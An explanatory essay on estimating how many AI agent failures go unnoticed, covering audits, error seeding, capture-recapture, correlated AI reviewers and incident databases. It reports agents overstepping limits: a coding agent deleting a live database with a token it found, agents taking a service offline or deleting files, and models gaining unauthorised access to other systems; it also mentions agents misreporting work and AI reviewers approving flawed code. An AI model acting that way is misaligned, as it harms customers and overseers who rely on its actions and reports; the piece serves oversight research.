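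An AI judge can still help if an expert checks a random sample of its work. Suppose the judge reads all 10,000 tasks and flags 1,000, or 10%. In a random sample of 500 tasks, the judge flags 50 and the expert finds 15 real failures. The judge overcounts by 35 in 500, or 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10% − 7% = 3%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the expert's sample measures the judge's error. A good judge makes the confidence interval narrower. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting with fixed error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Refined versions of the expert-checked method had a bias below 0.3 points.

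### Checking only what users flag

Many companies investigate only the tasks that somebody has flagged. If the shop checks its 36 flagged tasks and confirms that all of them failed, users have flagged every failure it knows of, so recall appears to be 100%.

Doctors call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, which confirms whether they have cancer, but few of the others do.

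| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Expected if everybody had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The last column applies a correction by the statisticians Begg and Greenes, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. It assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. Under that assumption, there are 117 cancers and the scan caught 67, so its true recall is about 57%.

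The assumption is doubtful if doctors chose those 40 patients because they seemed ill, since the rate of 5 in 40 would then be too high for the rest. The correction also depends on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found three cancers instead of five, recall would be 69%, and with seven it would be 49%. The shop would therefore need to choose the unflagged tasks at random and check enough of them to find more than a handful of failures.

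### Auditing risky tasks more often

A random audit mostly checks good work. In the example, the expert read 485 successful tasks to find 15 failures. If the shop knows which tasks are risky, such as those where a payment tool returned "ok" without a refund number, she can check more of them and then correct for it. Each failure she finds counts for one divided by its chance of being audited:

$$\text{estimated failures} = \sum_{\text{failures found}} \frac{1}{\text{chance of audit}}.$$

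| | Risky tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Audited | 250 | 250 |
| Chance of audit | 1 in 4 | 1 in 36 |
| Failures found | 50 | 3 |
| Estimated failures | 50 × 4 = 200 | 3 × 36 = 108 |

The total is 308. Without the weights, 53 failures in 500 would suggest 1,060.

More than a third of the estimate comes from three failed ordinary tasks, and finding a fourth would add 36 failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that estimates from a related method also vary a lot if a few failures carry most of the weight. Here the standard error is about 67 failures, not much better than the 76 of the simple random audit. Auditing about 150 risky and 350 ordinary tasks would reduce it to 62, so the shop can easily audit too many risky tasks.

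Ameur and colleagues recommend auditing each task with a probability proportional to how uncertain its outcome is, and estimating that uncertainty from a small random pilot. In their simulations, even the ideal version of this reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with auditing every task at the same rate. The gain is larger where failures are more concentrated. A better reason to weight an audit may be that it finds more failures (53 instead of 15), which gives the shop more to learn from.

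Every task also needs some chance of being audited. If the shop decides that address changes are safe and never audits them, weighting the audited tasks cannot correct for the failures it misses there.

### Planting errors

To find out how many failures its expert misses, the shop can hide some known errors in the work she reviews. GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* describes the classic version for software, in which testers look for real and planted faults together. The estimate is

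$$\text{real faults} = \text{real faults found} \times \frac{\text{planted faults}}{\text{planted faults found}}.$$

If the shop plants 50 faults and its reviewers find 40 of them and 24 real ones, there should be 24 × 50/40 = 30 real faults, six of them undiscovered.

This estimate holds only if planted and real faults are equally easy to find. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted faults but only 40% of the real ones, the 24 real faults they found imply a total of 60, with 36 still hidden. Their results would look the same if both kinds were equally easy to find.

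Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs, each with a real bug written by an AI model and an artificial one made by changing a single operation. Across all 12 models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. A company that used the artificial bugs to estimate how many real ones it missed would have underestimated by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easier to notice than an AI's own mistake, which sits in code that the AI generated to look right.

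The planted faults need checking too. In an early version of the test, six of the 120 "bugs" turned out to be harmless quirks of the simulator. They accounted for half of the bugs the models had supposedly missed.

Airports have planted test threats for decades. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer reports them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at one European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

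Officers who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. But they found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues conclude that the projected images are good for comparing officers, but that an officer who spots 90% of them won't necessarily spot 90% of real threats.

Part of the reason is that many of the images look unrealistic. Officers who rated 600 of them for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags.

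The shop could make its planted errors more realistic by reusing real failures from past audits, though someone has already found those failures. It also has to remove the planted errors before they reach a customer. The airport system handles this by notifying the officer immediately that the threat was an image, and she then inspects the bag again.

### Two reviewers and their overlap

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same work. One finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If she finds 30% of all failures, her 30 are 30% of the total:

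$$\hat N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100.$$

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 failures, so about 42 remain undiscovered. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), software teams use this kind of estimate to decide whether to continue an inspection, because little overlap between inspectors suggests that many defects remain.

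The estimate is too low if there are failures that neither reviewer can see. There might be another 100 of them, and the counts would still be 40, 30 and 12. It is also too low if some failures are easier for everyone to find, because the easy ones appear on both lists. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes variants of the method that allow bugs to differ in how easy they are to find. These variants need more than two reviewers to work well, and they can't count bugs that nobody can find.

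False alarms raise the estimate, because two reviewers rarely make the same one. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent checked the same 100 entries in a list of software bugs for mistakes. The person rejected 12 and the agent rejected 17, including six that the person also rejected. The formula gives 34 bad entries, but some of the rejections were probably wrong.

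Reviewers can also help estimate the chance of encountering a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates an upper limit on this chance by dividing the number of defects that appeared exactly once in a sample by the sample size. If the 15 failures in the random audit include five kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next task contains a new kind is at most about 5/500, or 1%. In the paper's simulations, the average estimate was never below the true figure.

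### When the reviewers are AI models

A company might have two AI models check its agent's work and apply capture-recapture to the failures each one finds, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

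Newer models haven't escaped this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of $\rho = 0.56$, where 0 would mean that they err independently. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

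$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

Suppose two reviewers with this correlation each miss 10% of 1,000 failures.

| | Independent reviewers | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 900 | 900 |
| Found by both | 810 | 860 |
| Found by at least one | 990 | 940 |
| Capture-recapture estimate of the total | 1,000 | 941 |
| Failures that both missed | 10 | 60 |

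With correlated reviewers, the company would conclude that one or two failures remain when there are 60.

PROBE shows how far off capture-recapture can be on real bugs. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, then had AI agents search for bugs in the code from before the fixes. On average, 57% of what one run of GPT-5.6 Luna reported also appeared in another run. Capture-recapture would therefore estimate that each run finds about 57% of all bugs, but each run found 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs.

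A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the agents' findings that matched no maintainer's fix, so most were real bugs, such as wrong arithmetic. The agents missed bugs that show up only in a particular environment or on the screen. Switching models helped little, since other models found 87% of the bugs the maintainers had fixed that Luna found in all nine runs, but only 5% of those Luna never found.

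Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and Kohli calculated that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. On law questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

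Mixing very different reviewers works better. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would add many false alarms. For the shop, a human expert or a program that queries the ledger is probably a better second reviewer than another AI model.

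### What an auditor needs

All four methods depend on someone who can recognise a failure, which usually takes expertise in the subject. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had identified before a code change was merged, and 64.2% of those they identified only afterwards. AI reviewers did worse on a company's internal code, partly because finding its bugs required more knowledge of the business or evidence from running the program.

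The auditor also needs the trajectory, to see whether the agent ran the tests it reported. She often needs the system of record too, because the trajectory can't reveal a missing refund if the payment tool wrongly returned "ok". She should not know whether the customer complained, since that could influence her verdict.

Auditors have to record the problems they find as well as a verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that AI reviewers sometimes described a defect in a code change and approved it anyway, perhaps because they thought the task didn't require the missing behavior. Auditors should also keep looking after they find the first problem. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the open model Llama 3.3 found 94% of security flaws in files that contained one, but 46% in files that contained nine. Missing some of the errors in a task affects a count of failed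 tasks less than a count of errors.

Even a careful expert with full access cannot always tell whether an agent failed. Sometimes no record holds the deciding fact, such as whether a kettle was really cracked. A user may have wanted a formal letter and never said so. A pricing plan may look sensible today and lose money next year. When two lawyers disagree about a contract, a third opinion would decide how the case is labeled but not which reading is correct.

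The auditor should count tasks she cannot decide on separately instead of passing them. If she finds 15 clear failures in 500 tasks and cannot decide on another 20, the failure rate in her sample is between 3% (15/500) and 7% (35/500). Auditing more tasks of the same kind would narrow the sampling interval around each figure, but the gap between them would remain.

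## Are the most harmful failures the least visible?

An audit counts a missing cent and a deleted database as one failure each, so an estimate of how many failures remain undiscovered doesn't show how much harm they do. People often suspect that the failures nobody notices are the worst ones. That could mean any of three claims:

- The average hidden failure does more harm than the average visible one.
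- Hidden failures together do more harm than visible ones.
- After a company has spent some time fixing its agent, most of the remaining faults are hidden.

Hidden failures can do more harm in total even if each does less on average. Suppose users react to 210 of an agent's 1,000 failures and miss 790, as the WildChat shares would imply. If a visible failure costs $30 on average and a hidden one $10, the visible failures cost $6,300 and the hidden ones $7,900. With these shares, hidden failures do more harm in total unless the average visible failure costs at least 790/210 ≈ 3.8 times as much as the average hidden one. If users noticed half of all failures, as in WildChat's longer conversations, whichever kind did more harm on average would also do more in total.

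### Repairs leave hidden faults behind

The argument for the third claim is that teams repair the faults they know about. Suppose an agent starts with 100 faults, and severity is unrelated to visibility. Each month the team repairs half of the severe faults that users notice and a tenth of the mild faults that users notice. It finds 2% of the hidden faults by accident.

| Kind of fault | At the start | Repaired each month | Left after a year |
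|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, visible | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| Mild, visible | 25 | 10% | 7 |
| Severe, hidden | 25 | 2% | 20 |
| Mild, hidden | 25 | 2% | 20 |

After a year, about 85% of the remaining faults are hidden, including nearly all the severe ones. The average hidden fault is now worse than the average visible one, which wasn't true at the start. Repair can therefore make the first claim true of a product as it ages, even if it was false when the product was new.

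The result changes if severe hidden faults are easier to find than mild ones. If the team finds and repairs 20% of the severe ones each month instead of 2%, only about two are left after a year. Three-quarters of all remaining faults are still hidden, but only about 8% of the hidden ones are severe. The third claim holds in both cases, but how much the remaining faults matter depends on how much sooner people find the severe ones.

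This selection also takes time. After four months, 72% of the faults in the table would be hidden. If the provider then replaces the model behind the agent, the new model will have its own mix of faults and the selection will start again, though the bad work the old model delivered will remain.

### The database deleted in nine seconds

Agents have also done severe damage that people noticed immediately. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent decided by itself to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated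 file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been restored.

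Railway also fixed the problem within days, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Previously, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Customers can now undo both kinds. Railway presumably would not have acted so quickly if the agent had instead entered a wrong digit in a booking.

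Some parts of this very visible failure were hidden. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete data until the agent did so. After PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, some newer customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks, though he wrote this before Railway recovered the data.

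Other severe failures were just as obvious. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### A visible failure against a hidden one

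The main argument for the first claim is that a failure does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. For example, a hidden failure that costs $5 an hour and lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, costs $5,000 in total, ten times as much as a visible failure that costs $500 an hour and lasts one hour.

The hidden failure costs ten times as much here, but the result depends on several assumptions.

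| Assumption changed | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $5,000 |
| Someone finds the hidden failure after 3 days | $500 | $360 |
| Repairing the visible failure takes 30 hours | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| The hidden failure's hourly cost halves every 40 hours | $500 | $290 |
| Only one hidden failure in 20 ever does any harm | $500 | $250 on average |
| The hidden fault spreads to one more place every 100 hours | $500 | $27,500 |

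The PocketOS case shows that discovering a failure quickly limits the harm only if people can also repair it quickly. Crane knew about the deletion within minutes, but the harm continued for more than a day because nobody could quickly reverse the deletion.

A hidden error also often does less harm per hour as time passes. A wrong figure in a weekly sales report may do most of its damage on the day of the meeting, because nobody opens the report after that.

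The harm also depends on who loses the money. A hidden failure that takes $5 each from 1,000 customers probably does less damage than one that takes $5,000 from a single family. A visible failure that bankrupts a small company does harm that an hourly rate doesn't measure.

The most important assumption concerns the link between the size of the harm and the delay. Suppose time to discovery $T$ falls as the hourly harm $h$ rises, in the proportion $T \propto h^{-a}$. If the harm stops on discovery, the total is

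$$H = h \times T \propto h^{1-a}.$$

Failures with a high hourly cost do more total harm if $a$ is less than 1, and failures that take longer to notice do more if $a$ is greater than 1. In the example, the hourly cost falls by a factor of 100 and the delay rises by a factor of 1,000, so $a$ is 1.5. If $a$ is exactly 1, every failure costs the same in total. This would happen, for instance, if an accountant investigated whenever a loss reached $500, because she would then investigate a leak of $5 an hour after 100 hours.

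The answer depends on whether doubling a failure's hourly harm makes people discover it more than twice as fast, which nobody seems to have measured for agents.

### Do people find severe harm sooner?

Data on ordinary software provides a little evidence that more harmful failures are harder to notice. Security flaws are more dangerous than most bugs, and the medians from Qu and from Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that they stay hidden about five times as long in the Linux kernel. However, the two studies used different dating methods, and security flaws are a special case. A flaw does no harm and produces no symptoms until someone exploits it, so delay gives attackers more time to find it but doesn't add harm every hour.

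Severe harm can also be obvious while its cause stays hidden. In the UK, the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, produced false shortfalls from 1999 onward, and courts wrongly convicted people who ran local branches. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports more than 700 wrongful prosecutions and explains that the auditors treated the software's output as the truth. Horizon wasn't an AI system, but an agent that writes entries in a company's books could cause the same problem. People would see the shortfall and might blame a cashier.

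Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems, and one of these intrusions had gone undetected for months (TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026)).

Another argument for the first claim is that the most important work is often the hardest to check, and in Greenblatt's experience agents misreport mostly on work that is hard to check. The argument is plausible for a security design or a long-term pricing plan. But people also check important work more carefully. A company will pay a lawyer to read a merger contract that an agent drafted, while nobody will check an office party invitation that closely. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

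But many errors go unnoticed because they are trivial. If an agent recommends ten restaurants and one has closed, most people will never find out, and they lose nothing. Some errors disappear without anyone finding them. If an agent records 41 kettles in stock instead of 14, the next stock count corrects the number. A faulty function does no harm if the developer deletes it before it runs. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues trained on defective chips were about as good as the one trained on healthy chips.

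### What incident collections record

Collections of real incidents can't show whether hidden failures are more harmful than visible ones. They contain only failures that somebody discovered and reported, and people are more likely to investigate and report large harms.

An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose there are 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden failures, and 1% of each are severe. People discover all the visible failures, 5% of the mild hidden ones, and 30% of the severe hidden ones, because the damage prompts an investigation. Of the discovered failures, 20% of the severe ones and 0.1% of the mild ones then enter the collection.

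| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures that happen | 100 | 100 |
| Mild failures that happen | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Severe failures discovered | 100 | 30 |
| Mild failures discovered | 9,900 | 495 |
| Severe failures in the collection | 20 | 6 |
| Mild failures in the collection | 10 | 0.5 |
| Severe share of the collection | 67% | 92% |

This collection makes hidden failures look more likely to be severe than visible ones, although in reality 1% of each are severe. It also contains more than four times as many visible failures as hidden ones, although the two are equally common.

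Existing collections also lack the necessary information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, which covers the PocketOS case, contains one date, 24 April 2026, and no field for when the failure was discovered. This doesn't matter for PocketOS, but it can for other cases. Under the database's editorial guide, editors should enter the date of the event or, if they don't know it, the date when harm first occurred, and after that the date of a legal filing or first report. Editors are least likely to know the event date of a failure that stayed hidden for a long time, so some hidden failures probably appear in the database as if they had happened on the day they were reported.

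*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of incidents involving agents. It codes how each event became public, how independently the agent acted and whether anyone suffered real harm, but it describes no field for time to discovery. The researchers planned to record financial loss and whether the damage was reversible, but left both out of the analysis because public reports so rarely gave these details. Of the 92 records of failures without an attacker, 87 involve real harm, which suggests that near misses of this kind seldom become public. The researchers acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents, and warn against using their counts as failure rates.

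Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their 695 incidents, which rarely include failures that organizations caught internally or never noticed. The two databases they used don't record whether the outcome could be undone or who was harmed.

Comparing incident databases doesn't reveal how many failures nobody noticed. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one database and 16 in the other, with six in both. Capture-recapture would put the total at 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53. But both databases rely largely on public reports, so this would be an estimate of only the incidents that the press and similar sources covered.

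Reports of visible failures can also be wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

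Bajaj's collection is unusual because it records both how severe each incident was and how long it took to detect. It contains 36 public incidents involving AI and other software, and Bajaj labelled 19 of them (53%) as silent.

| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median hours to detection | Critical or high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0% | 2 | 71% |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 40% | 48 | 85% |
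| Safety and compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 | 92% |
| Model drift | 4 | 50% | 120 | 67% |
| Evaluation | 5 | 100% | 720 | 60% |

The failures that took longest to detect were the least often severe, which is very weak evidence against the first claim. Bajaj alone assigned the severity and detection labels, and most of the groups are tiny. The severity column also seems to include some of the 14 composite cases that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns, since 71% can't be a share of four incidents.

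The labels are also hard to reconcile. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one that people discover weeks to months later. If more than half of the incidents were silent in that sense, the median time to detection would be at least a week, but it is 72 hours. "Silent" here means that no monitoring alert fired, so it includes failures that users complained about.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) has a more promising design. It catalogues incidents from one research group's climate and environmental-data agents, using session logs, code histories and later reviews, and reports how long the persistent data defects lasted. A company could do the same with its own agents, although the catalogue would still contain only the defects that somebody had found.

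### Ranking faults by severity, frequency and detectability

Engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which faults to fix first. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency, and for how hard it is to detect. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" and starts with the highest. A fault that is hard to detect therefore moves up the list, but FMEA rates severity separately and doesn't assume that hidden faults are more severe.

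Here are some invented ratings for an agent, with the detection rating based on how easily people notice the failure afterwards.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the live database | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Claims a refund it never made | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |
| Pays a toaster refund a cent short | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |

The missing cent ranks above the deleted database. Critics object that the ratings for severity, frequency and detection are only ranks, so multiplying them makes little sense. A severity of 10 doesn't mean ten times as bad as a severity of 1, and a deleted database may cost millions of times as much as a missing cent. Very different faults can also get the same product. In 2019, the American and German car-industry associations replaced the product with a table that considers severity first, then frequency, then detection.

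The detection rating is also easy to misread. In standard FMEA, it describes whether existing checks would catch a fault before it reaches the customer. Nothing stopped the PocketOS agent, so the deletion would get a 10, even though everybody saw it afterwards. The product of its ratings would rise from 20 to 200, well above the missing cent's.

Real quantities avoid some of these problems. Suppose the shop's agent would delete the database once in ten years at a cost of $50,000, makes 50 false refund claims a month at $48 each, and shortchanges 10,000 toaster customers a year by a cent. The yearly costs are

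$$0.1 \times 50{,}000 = 5{,}000, \qquad 600 \times 48 = 28{,}800, \qquad 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$$

dollars. The most expensive failure and the cheapest one are both hidden, and the visible one is in between.

An FMEA also covers only the failures that the team thinks of. Wang and colleagues suggest that the incidents they collected could give teams concrete cases. That would help with deletions and outages, but a list of public incidents would include few of the failures that people don't notice.

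### Data that would test each claim

To test whether the average hidden failure is worse than the average visible one, a company would need a random audit that records how much harm each failure did and whether the user reacted to it. Severe failures are rare, so the audit would have to be large. If 3% of tasks fail and 1% of failures are severe, an auditor would have to check about 33,000 tasks to find ten severe failures. At half an hour per task, that is more than 16,000 hours. Auditing high-stakes tasks more often would reduce the hours needed.

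A company could partly answer this question more cheaply from its own accounts. Whenever it corrects an agent's error, for example by issuing a late refund or settling a claim, it could record when the error happened, who discovered it and when, and what it cost. These records would show whether people discover costly errors disproportionately faster, at least among the errors they discover. Insurers that cover losses caused by agents may collect similar data from many companies.

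Testing the claim about total harm requires both the accounts, which show the harm from failures that people found, and the audit, which gives an estimate of the rest. Measuring harm to outsiders, such as the stranger who lost a place on a waitlist, would require a separate survey of the people the agent's work affects.

The easiest claim to test is that the share of failures users react to falls as the team repairs what they complain about. The company would audit the same agent at launch and again after six and twelve months, using a similar mix of tasks each time. If the share doesn't fall, the claim is wrong. If it does fall, users may have stopped checking. To test for that, the company would plant the same harmless errors in each audit. If users still catch them as often as they did at launch, the fall came from a change in the agent's failures.
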